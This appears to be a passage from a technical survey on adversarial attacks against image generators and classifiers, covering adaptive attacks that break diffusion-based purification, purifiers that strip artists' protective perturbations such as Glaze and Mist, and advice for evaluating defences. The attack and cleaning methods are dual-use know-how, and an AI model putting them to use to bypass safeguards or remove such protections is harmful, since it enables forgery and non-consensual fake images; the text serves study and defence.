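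A perfect projection would return an adversarial image unchanged if the image were already in the generator's range. Detection based on reconstruction error would also fail, because the error would be zero, lower than for an unmanipulated photograph. Defense-GAN resisted these images only because its projection is imprecise. Gradient descent ended at a slightly different image, which the classifier often labelled correctly.

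Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, completed the break. They started with an idealised attacker who may choose two latent codes. Suppose that a real picture and its altered version differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and that each lies within $\eta$ of the range. By the triangle inequality, their projections differ by at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$. The worst that can happen to the classifier $C$ is therefore no worse than the solution of

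$$\max_{z,\,z'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\| \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two classifications disagree. The search looks for two nearly identical images in the range that the classifier treats differently. For a classifier that judges the gender of faces, 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit received different labels. But none of these images fooled the complete defence, again because of its imprecise projection.

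An attacker normally starts from a particular photograph, which neither image in such a pair has to resemble. For the attack on Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues therefore kept the real picture $x$ fixed and searched for a single code whose image was close to it. They also added random noise to that image during the search and averaged over 100 draws, as in EOT, so that the result would still work if the projection missed it slightly.

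This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on digits to 3% under the settings of Athalye and colleagues, who had let the defender's search run for 20,000 steps. With the original 200 steps, the projection varied more from run to run and the attacker had to try several noise sizes for each picture. Accuracy was then 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore describes Defense-GAN as broken. The attack used the same limit on the size of the change as the earlier one. A typical pixel could change by about 14% of the brightness range, so the alterations may be visible.

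The generator's range itself contains adversarial images, and a more exact projection reproduces them more faithfully, so it would not have made the defence work. The defender has to remove the weakness from the classifier. Jalal and colleagues tried to do this by adding the pairs they had found to ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose from 89.9% to 96.3% for changes of the size used in training. For changes two thirds larger, it was still 95.2%, compared with 76.1% for adversarial training alone. That drop is remarkably small, and Athalye and colleagues list an attack that gains little from a larger limit as a sign of misleading gradients, so a stronger attack might give a lower figure.

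### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models can project an image without a search. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which first adds random noise to the attacked picture, as diffusion training would up to a chosen step $t^*$. The diffusion model then denoises the picture from step $t^*$ down to zero, drawing fresh noise along the way, and the classifier receives the result. This process is called *purification*. The diffusion model is trained without information about the attack or the classifier, so the same purifier can protect many classifiers without retraining any of them.

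The defender's main choice is $t^*$, which sets how much noise DiffPure adds. At zero, DiffPure returns the attacker's picture unchanged. At the full amount, nothing of the picture remains and the model generates an unrelated one. A useful $t^*$ adds enough noise to cover the attacker's fine changes but leaves the main shapes recognisable. On CIFAR-10, setting $t^*$ to 7.5% of the full schedule gave 91.0% accuracy on clean pictures and 77.4% under a BPDA attack. At 10%, these were 89.0% and 81.4%. For large photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues used up to 40% or 50%.

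The method is supported by a theorem showing that the distributions of attacked and clean pictures move steadily closer together as noise increases. The theorem doesn't establish how close they are at the chosen $t^*$, though, and a rough calculation from typical settings suggests that they may still be far apart. At 10% of the schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for pixel values between −1 and 1. An attack limited to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per value, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, moves each value by at most 0.06. For any single value, the noise is therefore about five times as large as the attack.

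But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the attacker changes all of them by the full amount, the change has a length of 3.3, or about ten standard deviations of the noise in that direction. Projecting latent codes onto a known trigger separates manipulated codes from clean ones in the same way, even when the shift is too small to see in any single coordinate. The noise hides the attack from the eye, but most of the information about it remains, and the result depends on how the denoising network responds to it.

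DiffPure seemed to work very well in the first tests. Nie and colleagues measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 70.6% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. The best classifier that used adversarial training without extra data reached 65.2%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DiffPure reached 40.9% with ResNet-50, a common classifier, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

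They also compared DiffPure with other generative models on a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The attack combined BPDA and EOT.

| Method of projection | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, code found by optimisation | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, code from an encoder, then optimised | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, code from an encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
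| DiffPure, 50% of the noise schedule | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The methods that preserved clean pictures best gave the least protection. A method that closely reproduces the uploaded picture probably also reproduces the attacker's change, as happened with Defense-GAN.

### How weak tests made purification look strong

Computing an exact gradient of DiffPure requires running the denoising network many times and storing the intermediate results of each step, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Evaluators therefore used shortcuts. Many used BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. This was enough to break PixelDefend, but it ignores how the attack changes the denoising network's output, which determines whether an attack on DiffPure succeeds. Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second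 equation backwards. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, took the gradient from a purification that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This *surrogate* fitted into memory, so the attacker could differentiate through all of it. With 20 random draws per gradient and 200 attack steps, the attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% under the adjoint method. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that keeps its output similar to the uploaded picture, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

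Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for adversarially trained classifiers, is poorly suited to testing random defences. With the same surrogate, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.8% under plain projected gradient descent, which takes small steps and returns to the permitted range after each.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) avoided the memory problem without shortening the purification. It stored only the intermediate pictures, then recomputed the network's internal values one segment at a time when calculating gradients. It also added a term to the attack's objective that pushed the partly denoised picture away from the noisy picture at the same stage, which gave the search a useful gradient early in the chain. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 40.9% to 28.1% on ImageNet.

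Kang and colleagues' results for DiffPure are all whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested 64 pictures or a small multiple of 64. With 64 pictures, chance alone can easily move a result near 47% by six points, so the close agreement with Lee and Kim is reassuring but partly luck.

Even with an exact gradient, an attack is unreliable if it averages over too few random draws or stops too soon. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, makes this criticism of earlier tests that computed full gradients. It also objects that Lee and Kim's surrogate doesn't give the full gradient.

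Most evaluators also made a scoring error. They purified each finished adversarial picture only once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. But purification is random, so an attacker whose picture fails once may succeed by resubmitting it. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore scored several purifications of each picture. They also argued that EOT can weaken an attack, because averaging over all draws mixes gradients that point in different directions. Their attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit, and it worked within 10 to 30 iterations.

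Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, accept the criticism of the scoring but dispute the remedy. In their tests, additions such as those in DiffHammer and DiffAttack weakened the attacks. They traced much of the earlier difficulty to software errors. In some programs, rounding gave the denoising network slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when purifying the picture. Other programs left out part of the gradient for purifiers that compare their output with the uploaded picture. They corrected these errors and averaged over up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.

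Robust accuracy fell below 17.2% when the gradients were correct and an attack counted as successful if any of several purifications failed. Kassis and colleagues explain this with a theorem that identifies the denoising network as the attack's target. Purification should return natural pictures, but only if that network works as intended. When an attacker follows the exact gradient through the purifier, the search changes the denoising path, so the purifier produces the adversarial picture. The theorem doesn't establish how often an attack must succeed, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

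The table lists the main re-evaluations. The figures in the last two rows are based on different rules from the others, and the text after the table explains the last row.

| Test | Defence and data | Earlier robust accuracy | Later robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 46.9% |
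| Kang and colleagues | DiffPure, ImageNet | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | A purifier with discrete steps, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffPure, CIFAR-10, larger classifier | 71.3% | 45.3% |
| Kassis and colleagues, several tries | Diffusion purification | – | below 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Diffusion purification | – | about 0% |

Kassis and colleagues also tried to repair the defence by purifying several copies of each picture and taking the most common label, so that one unlucky draw would not decide the result. This majority vote preserved some robustness against attacks with the usual limit on each pixel. They then adapted a technique from attacks on image watermarks that changes many neighbouring pixels together in smooth, low-frequency patterns. The purifier tends to keep these changes because they look more like natural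 variation in a photograph. Even with the majority vote, this attack reduced robust accuracy to about zero.

### What remains of the robustness claims

The low-frequency attack limits how different the picture looks but not how much each pixel changes, so it doesn't refute a claim about changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. Under that older limit, diffusion purification with a majority vote still offers partial protection, even against an attacker with exact gradients. But someone who alters a real upload has no reason to stay within that limit as long as the picture still looks harmless.

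Claims of robustness against attackers without access to gradients have held up better. Kang and colleagues tested DiffPure against two such attacks, which try changes and observe the results, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. This protection is useful for a service whose models are entirely private, but the result is little evidence of robustness for a service whose purifier and classifier can both be downloaded.

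Some variants of purification mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label, and better attacks can't overturn that guarantee. Kassis and colleagues point out that these guarantees cover only small changes and require thousands of random samples for each picture, which is too much computation for most services.

Purification has mostly lost its claimed advantage over adversarial training. Lee and Kim designed an improved version that purifies a picture eight times, with little noise at first and more at the end, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10, it reached 55.8% accuracy under their attack, nine points better than DiffPure, but the best adversarially trained classifier reached 66.0%. On ImageNet, the improved version was slightly ahead, at 42.2% to 39.1%, but the attack on it ran for only 20 steps instead of 200. Since these tests used approximate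 gradients, purification's true accuracy is probably lower.

Nie and colleagues had found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim, using the surrogate gradient, found that it made such classifiers less robust. One scored 69.0% without purification and 58.2% with it.

Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) cleans the picture by optimisation with a diffusion model, and tests this defence against the low-frequency attack. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, which supports the result of Kassis and colleagues, while TARO remained substantially more robust. The test used 64 pictures and averaged each gradient over 20 draws, far fewer than the 128 that Kassis and colleagues could use. Using too few draws has made several earlier purifiers look more robust than they were, so TARO's advantage needs to be tested with a longer attack before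 anyone relies on it.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) shows how much evaluation details such as the number of attack iterations still matter. It studies purifiers that clean the web page images AI agents use to make decisions, and its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step. When the attack was extended to 180 iterations on 20 pages, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points with one purifier and 15 with another. Stopping at the same earlier iteration for both would have overstated the second purifier's robustness far more than the first's.

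In a test on ten pages, the same study let the attacker change each colour value by up to half the brightness range. This is enough to turn a whole page almost uniformly grey, yet the agents still decided correctly in 30% to 35% of cases. Unless agents can guess correctly that often, the attack probably missed some changes that would have fooled them, so the accuracies at smaller limits may be somewhat too high.

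### When the protected system draws pictures

None of these percentages transfers directly to an image generator, because most of the attacks only had to make a classifier give any wrong answer. Making a generator produce a particular forbidden picture is harder, so purification might stop that kind of attack more often than the figures suggest. Ruining an edit is closer to what the experiments tested, since almost any large error will do.

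Purification does more harm to honest users of an image generator than to those of a classifier, though. A classifier can recognise a dog after purification has redrawn its fur, but someone who uploads a photograph of a particular dog wants its fur unchanged. Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't measure this loss, so a service would have to compare honest edits with and without purification, especially in faces, lettering and other details that a generative model tends to change. Nie and colleagues also warn that their method can't remove attacks that alter colours.

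Steering the purifier towards the uploaded picture helps preserve these details, but it also helps restore the attacker's changes. In Lee and Kim's results, GDMP without steering labelled 87.7% of clean pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 38.4%. Steering it to keep the output structurally similar to the input raised accuracy on clean pictures to 93.8% but cut robust accuracy to 6.9%.

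Projection leaves an image unchanged if it is already in the generator's range, and that range can include unwanted images. Pasquini and colleagues found latent codes from which small GANs produced pictures unlike anything in their training data, and Jalal and colleagues found codes whose images fooled a classifier. Projection onto a narrow generator, such as one that draws only faces, will still distort many other uploads. A diffusion model trained on all kinds of photographs can reproduce almost any photograph, so it may remove a faint adversarial pattern but will keep forbidden content that is plainly visible.

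To protect the encoder of a latent diffusion model, a service has to purify an upload's pixels before encoding them. Editing tools that add noise to an upload and denoise it under a new prompt already do something very similar to DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues note, but in a latent diffusion model they add the noise after encoding. If the attacker's change has already moved the compressed code a long way, adding noise and denoising may not undo the change. Purifying the pixels first takes an additional model and more time. The delay ruled DiffPure out for real-time classifiers but matters less to a service that already needs several seconds for each picture. Purification can also remove a perturbation that an artist added to protect the image.

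An adaptive attacker would then have to compute gradients through the purifier, the encoder, the denoising steps of the edit and possibly the decoder. This is slower than attacking a classifier, but Kang and colleagues' method of recomputing one segment at a time also works for long chains.

The majority vote gave classifiers some protection within the usual pixel limit, but it has no direct equivalent for pictures, because averaging several edits would produce a blur. The service could instead edit several purified copies of an upload and withhold the result if the edits differ too much. It would first have to measure how much edits of an unmanipulated picture differ, and every request would take several times as much computation.

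## Cleaning images before a model edits or imitates them

Illustrators use programs such as Glaze and Mist to add perturbations to their images that make their style harder to imitate. Someone who posts a photograph can use PhotoGuard to disrupt attempts to edit it, or Anti-DreamBooth to hinder attempts to train a model on their face.

Purification can remove these protective perturbations as well as malicious ones. The person who added a protective perturbation is usually the one at risk, and cleaning the picture lets a generator edit or imitate it against that person's wishes. This helps a forger who sells imitations of a living illustrator's work, someone who makes a humiliating fake photograph of an acquaintance, and a company that wants training data its owners have refused to give. It also helps people with no bad intentions, such as a customer whose editing tool fails on a picture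 they have licensed.

### What the perturbations aim at

PhotoGuard's simpler version targets the encoder of a latent diffusion model. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, describe it as a search for a picture $\hat{x}$ that looks like the original $x$ but has the code of something else, such as a plain grey image:

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ \|\mathcal{E}(\hat{x}) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

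Here $\varepsilon$ is the most any colour value may change, usually 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Glaze also works through the encoder, but its target is a version of the same artwork in another style, so a model trained on the result should learn the wrong style.

Anti-DreamBooth instead targets the denoising network, making its noise predictions as inaccurate as possible. Mist combines the two approaches.

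It is harder to disrupt fine-tuning, in which a forger trains an existing model further on a few of the victim's pictures, because the model can adapt to the perturbation. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, write the protector's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{\theta}\ L(x + \delta;\, \theta)$$

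where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L$ is its training error. The protector wants a perturbation that even the best weights fit poorly. But finding those weights requires the perturbation, and finding the perturbation requires the weights. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates, training a stand-in model for a few steps and then improving the perturbation against it.

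The encoder seems to be the weakest part. When Yang and colleagues bypassed it and perturbed the compressed codes directly, the decoded pictures changed in style, and the fine-tuned model reproduced them with little further damage. A forger who uses a different encoder, or restores the pixels before encoding, may therefore avoid most of the effect.

### Imitating an artist from protected work

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed the forger could obtain only protected pictures. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures, with or without cleaning them first, and generated new images from ten prompts.

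Five annotators compared each result with an image from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the forger's version. A rate of 50% means the two are indistinguishable, and perfect protection would keep the rate near zero.

The most effective cleaning method had a median success rate above 40% for all three tools, using only software that existed before the protections came out. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the model's prior knowledge of famous painters doesn't explain the result.

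Glaze performed poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. The forger's version won 30% of comparisons, although Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning program, which artists cannot control.

A forger can also try several methods and keep the best picture. For all three tools, the best of four pictures beat a single attempt made from unprotected art. Part of that advantage comes from having four attempts instead of one, but a real forger would have that advantage too.

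The protection varied greatly between artists. Imitations made from protected work were least successful for artists whose unprotected work also produced poor imitations, and the tools gave artists no way to check how vulnerable they were. The annotators were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. Artists might notice failures of style that these annotators missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are also potential customers, so an artist can still lose work to an imitation that convinces them.

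Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they designed to resist the methods in the study. *GLEAN* (2024) then reported promising results from a cleaner trained on images protected with that version. Glaze's developers have objected that cleaning loses information and lowers image quality. Lower quality would matter to a forger, but Hönig and colleagues had asked about quality and style separately and found very similar success rates for both.

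### Learning to recognise the perturbation

Anyone who can download a protection program can use it to produce examples for training a cleaner. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did this with several programs. Its network learns what the perturbations look like, reconstructs the one in a given picture and subtracts it.

LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged no unprotected ones. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) offer an explanation in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. They found that the perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade are regular patterns that follow the content of the picture, which makes them easier to detect than random noise of similar strength. Applying both programs to the same picture made the pattern easier to detect.

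Unlike Glaze, Nightshade is meant to give companies a reason to respect requests not to use an artist's work. It tries to corrupt a model's understanding of a concept, for example by making a model learn about cats from pictures of dogs. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that even a detected perturbation would serve this purpose if the company left the picture out of its training data. But LightShed lets the company clean the picture and use it anyway. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent.

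LightShed's cleaning may be less reliable than its detection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to draw cats from pictures protected with Mist and asked 15 people to compare the results with cats from unprotected pictures. Participants preferred cats from unprotected pictures to those from pictures cleaned by LightShed in more than 85% of comparisons, but showed no statistically significant preference between cats from unprotected pictures and those from uncleaned, Mist-protected pictures. Either Mist did little damage in this test or the study, with about 20 image pairs for each method, was too small to measure it. The result is therefore better evidence that LightShed harmed these pictures than that Mist had protected them.

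### Cleaning with ordinary image models

Pleimling and colleagues mainly tested whether a forger still needs a specialised tool to remove an image's protection. They simply asked general-purpose image models to remove the noise from pictures carrying one of six kinds of protection or watermark. For pictures protected by UnGANable, a program designed to prevent GANs from reconstructing a face, this cleaning raised the share of reconstructions that matched the right person from 0% to 77.8%.

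In another test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. An automatic classifier placed Van Gogh among its three most likely artists for 1.3% of the generated pictures when the paintings were not cleaned first, 48.2% when a specialised cleaner was used and 74.6% when a general-purpose model was used. Even with the general-purpose model, it ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1%. The recovery was large, but it is unclear how complete it was because there is no comparable figure for unprotected paintings.

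In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested cleaning on 2,100 editing tasks involving portraits, objects and animals. They protected the pictures with six methods built against one version of Stable Diffusion, cleaned them with a model of a different design, and then edited them. They trained the cleaner for four hours on one graphics card, using about 2,000 public photographs with added random noise and no protected pictures.

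The table compares each edit with the same edit of the unprotected original. A higher signal-to-noise ratio and a lower FID mean the protection had less effect.

| Protection | Signal-to-noise, not cleaned | Signal-to-noise, cleaned | FID, not cleaned | FID, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 dB | 18.53 dB | 60.42 | 24.53 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 dB | 19.35 dB | 78.75 | 21.07 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 dB | 19.32 dB | 53.47 | 19.89 |
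| Mist | 14.57 dB | 17.87 dB | 71.83 | 29.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 dB | 17.52 dB | 69.90 | 33.87 |
| SDS | 16.03 dB | 19.14 dB | 42.55 | 22.23 |
| None | – | 19.58 dB | – | 19.30 |

The last row gives a realistic upper limit, because cleaning slightly changes an unprotected picture too. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard had almost no effect after cleaning. PhotoGuard still lowered the editor's score by about 2 decibels, though adjusting the cleaner reduced this to 1.3. These were strong versions of the protections, and Zhao and colleagues describe the visible distortion they caused as near the limit of what people would accept.

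Cleaning also restored models' ability to imitate artists' styles. For three artists, an automatic classifier recognised the intended style in 0.7% of pictures from a model that had learned from Mist-protected work. After cleaning, this rose to 99.3%, compared with 99.7% for unprotected work. This test used a weaker perturbation, limited to 8 brightness levels. Hönig and colleagues also consider such automatic measures of style unreliable, so their human ratings are the better guide to how convincing an imitation looks.

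A protection can fail even when no one is trying to remove it. Saving the protected pictures as compressed JPEGs brought the edits closer to normal for all six protections. Zhao and colleagues also uploaded pictures to five widely used editors, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and report that all five edited protected pictures about as well as unprotected ones. Their evidence is example images rather than a large measured comparison, but the result fits the general pattern that a perturbation built for one model often has little effect on another.

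Protectors face the same problem with newer generators. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt three protections for a recent editor. The perturbations damaged its edits, but cleaning the images with a different model again removed much of the damage.

### Perturbations built to survive cleaning

Yang and colleagues' method, AntiPure, attacks the cleaner itself. It adds a pattern to an image that makes a diffusion purifier leave unnatural fine textures in its output. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned images then learns these textures along with the face.

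Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure against a purifier called GrIDPure on two collections of faces, with 50 people in each. In one collection, the similarity between generated faces and the real person was 0.61 with AntiPure after cleaning, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 with four earlier protections. Faces from a model trained on unprotected photographs scored 0.69. The person therefore probably remains recognisable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the textures at least help viewers see that the image is fake, but they didn't test this with viewers.

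AntiPure's search had access to the purifier's weights, but the purifier's settings were not adapted to counter AntiPure. More cleaning made AntiPure more effective, so someone who recognised it could clean less or use another purifier. AntiPure still reduced similarity the most when Yang and colleagues trained a different version of Stable Diffusion on the cleaned faces, but that test used the same purifier. They present the method as a diagnostic test of purifiers and a complement to existing protections.

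BlurGuard makes the perturbation harder to tell apart from the picture. Many protections add too much fine detail, which purifiers are good at removing. BlurGuard smooths the perturbation by different amounts in different regions so the picture keeps a natural balance of coarse and fine detail.

Kim and colleagues tested it against seven existing cleaning methods and, for each picture, counted only the result from the method that removed the most protection. Here FID measures how much edits of protected pictures differ from edits of the originals, so a higher value is better for the owner.

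| Protection | FID before cleaning | FID after cleaning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| SDS | 189 | 91 | 48% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 39% |

The last column overstates BlurGuard's advantage. BlurGuard keeps nearly all its effect partly because that effect was much smaller before cleaning. After cleaning, its score was only 10% higher than that of AdvDM, the next best. Its lead was 22% when the editor replaced the surroundings of a face. The main test used only 80 source pictures, and FID is unreliable for small sets of images.

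Choosing the best of seven methods for each picture is a demanding test, but all seven already existed and none was designed to remove BlurGuard. Neither Pleimling and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included BlurGuard in their later tests, so its resistance to their cleaners is unknown. VINE, a watermark that also avoids fine detail, gives a reason for caution. It remained detectable in 88% of pictures after cleaning with a general-purpose model, but a much simpler alteration reduced this to 7%.

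### Who moves last

Adaptive attacks defeated purification when it protected classifiers, but purification usually defeats the protective perturbations artists add to their images. Much of the difference comes from timing. An attacker can study a classifier's purifier and then design an image to get past it, whereas an artist has to choose a perturbation before knowing which purifier a forger will use, and that purifier may not exist yet.

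A short formula, which doesn't come from these papers, shows the consequence. Let $h(\delta, P)$ be the damage that a published perturbation $\delta$ still does to an edit or imitation after cleaning method $P$, and let $\mathcal{P}_t$ be the set of methods available at time $t$. A forger who can try them all faces

$$H_t(\delta) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t} h(\delta, P)$$

Old cleaning methods remain available as new ones appear, so $\mathcal{P}_t$ only grows and $H_t$ can only stay the same or fall. An image that withstands every cleaning method today may lose its protection later.

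Replacing the picture with a newly protected copy helps little, because the forger may already have the old version or find it in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues add that older pictures with weak or no protection make imitation easier, even if the artist protects all new work well.

Knowing the cleaner in advance would help the protector, but perhaps less than expected. Pleimling and colleagues modified UnGANable to run their own cleaner after every round of its search. They tested this version on 17 pictures whose protection the cleaner had previously defeated, and the cleaner still defeated 83% of them. A similar change to another protection failed completely. In the UnGANable test, the search stopped improving after four rounds, so a better search might have found a perturbation more resistant to cleaning. Attacks on classifiers with purified inputs also looked weak until researchers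 computed the gradients correctly.

A service that defends its own generator is in a better position than the artist. It can see suspicious uploads, limit repeated attempts and replace a broken check with a new one that every attacker must then face. The artist gets no warning, because the forger can experiment in private indefinitely. A company that has released its model's weights is closer to the artist's situation, since it can't recall downloaded copies.

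Perturbations still hinder people who use an affected model without cleaning their pictures. But people who rely on them for protection may publish work or photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Zhao and colleagues recommend combining perturbations with records of where a picture came from and enforcement by online platforms.

A service could also treat a recognised perturbation as a refusal of permission and decline to edit the picture. Detectors like LightShed's would then help protect pictures rather than help remove their protection. The service would need a way for owners to edit their own protected pictures, and the rule would not apply to anyone running a generator at home.

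## Judging whether a defence holds

Published results for defences are often too favourable, and few are checked by later work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counted one paper that re-tested existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Anyone who relies on a defence should therefore test it, or at least read its evaluation closely. Most advice on how to do this comes from research on classifiers, and some of it has to change for image generators.

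### Stating a claim that a test could refute

Carlini and colleagues ask the defender to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise a claim such as "the generator is protected against manipulated codes" is too vague for any experiment to contradict. A service could instead claim that an attacker who can submit any latent code, knows exactly how the latent check works and makes at most 1,000 requests will get a forbidden picture from fewer than 1% of them.

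*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict how an environment will change, adds the model version, the defence's settings, the number of queries and what the attacker observes. What the attacker observes matters for a latent check, because an attacker learns much more from seeing a p-value with every refusal than from seeing the refusal alone. The paper also warns against counting an intermediate effect as a successful attack. A forged latent code can pass the check, but the attack still fails if the generator can't draw the intended picture, as happened with ColorMNIST.

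A test should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though the defender may keep a small secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Noise that the service generates anew for each request meets both conditions. A fixed random pattern that the service adds to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing actual outputs with expected ones.

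### Choosing the threshold before the attack

The tester should set the detection threshold using unmanipulated inputs before running any attack, and not change it afterwards. Otherwise, the tester could choose a value that happens to separate the attacks from the unmanipulated inputs in that particular test. The published false-positive rate should come from unmanipulated inputs that were not used to set the threshold.

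Both sets have to resemble real use, including inverted photographs if the service accepts latent codes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) adjusted several detectors around a language model to refuse 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The refusal rate was different on other collections of harmless prompts.

For defences that refuse inputs, Carlini and colleagues also recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off between missing attacks and refusing honest inputs at every threshold. The curve helps readers compare two defences, but a service uses only one threshold and needs the error rates at that threshold.

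### Attacking the whole defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but better attacks weakened all thirteen.

One defence had a separate detector for each class a picture might belong to. To get past it, an attacker has to make the classifier pick a wrong class and fool that class's detector. The developers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, which used up much of the change it could make to the picture. An attack with a better objective reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at the same 5% false-positive rate, and from 55% to 37% for a second version of the defence.

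An attack on a latent check can also waste effort if its objective keeps rewarding a closer fit to the prior after the code has passed. This makes the picture less accurate for no benefit. The tester should run the real check at its real threshold and reward the attack only for passing the check while producing the intended picture.

Simple attacks are easier to get right. The developers of one detector tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one objective. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a much simpler search, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering the detector once. They warn that no automatic tool can tailor an attack to a defence in this way. The automatic tool AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. Results also depend on the quality of the attack software, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes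 AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations. Fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

When an attack fails, the tester has to find out whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks:

- Run the attack on the same system without the defence, where it should succeed.
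- If the defence draws random numbers, fix them to one value. An attack that still fails probably contains an error.
- Double the number of search steps. If success rises, the search had not finished.
- Try the attack on a defence that is already known to be broken, or build a broken one for the purpose.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a related test, designed so that an attack that finds nothing must be too weak.

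In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) followed much of this advice when they tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. They considered attackers who knew only the classifier, those who could also run the defence, and those who could compute gradients through it. They also trained a second network to imitate the compressor, in case the compressor's own gradients were misleading.

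Compressors that invent realistic detail resisted attacks best. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels, a classifier given images passed through the compressor MRIC was right 39% of the time at MRIC's most realistic setting and 27% at its least realistic. At 16 levels, these figures fell to 6% and 3%, as they should if the attack works. But the standard attack ran for only 10 steps, and Carlini and colleagues expect such attacks to need up to 100 or even 1,000, so the true accuracies may be lower.

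### Counting successes

Different attacks often succeed on different targets, so an average for each attack can hide how exposed the generator is. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ obtains target $x$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ targets, the figure to report is the left-hand side of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_a s_a(x)\ \ge\ \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_a(x)$$

Suppose two attacks each obtain 40 of 100 forbidden pictures, with 10 in common. A table of averages shows 40% for each, but an attacker who tries both obtains 70%.

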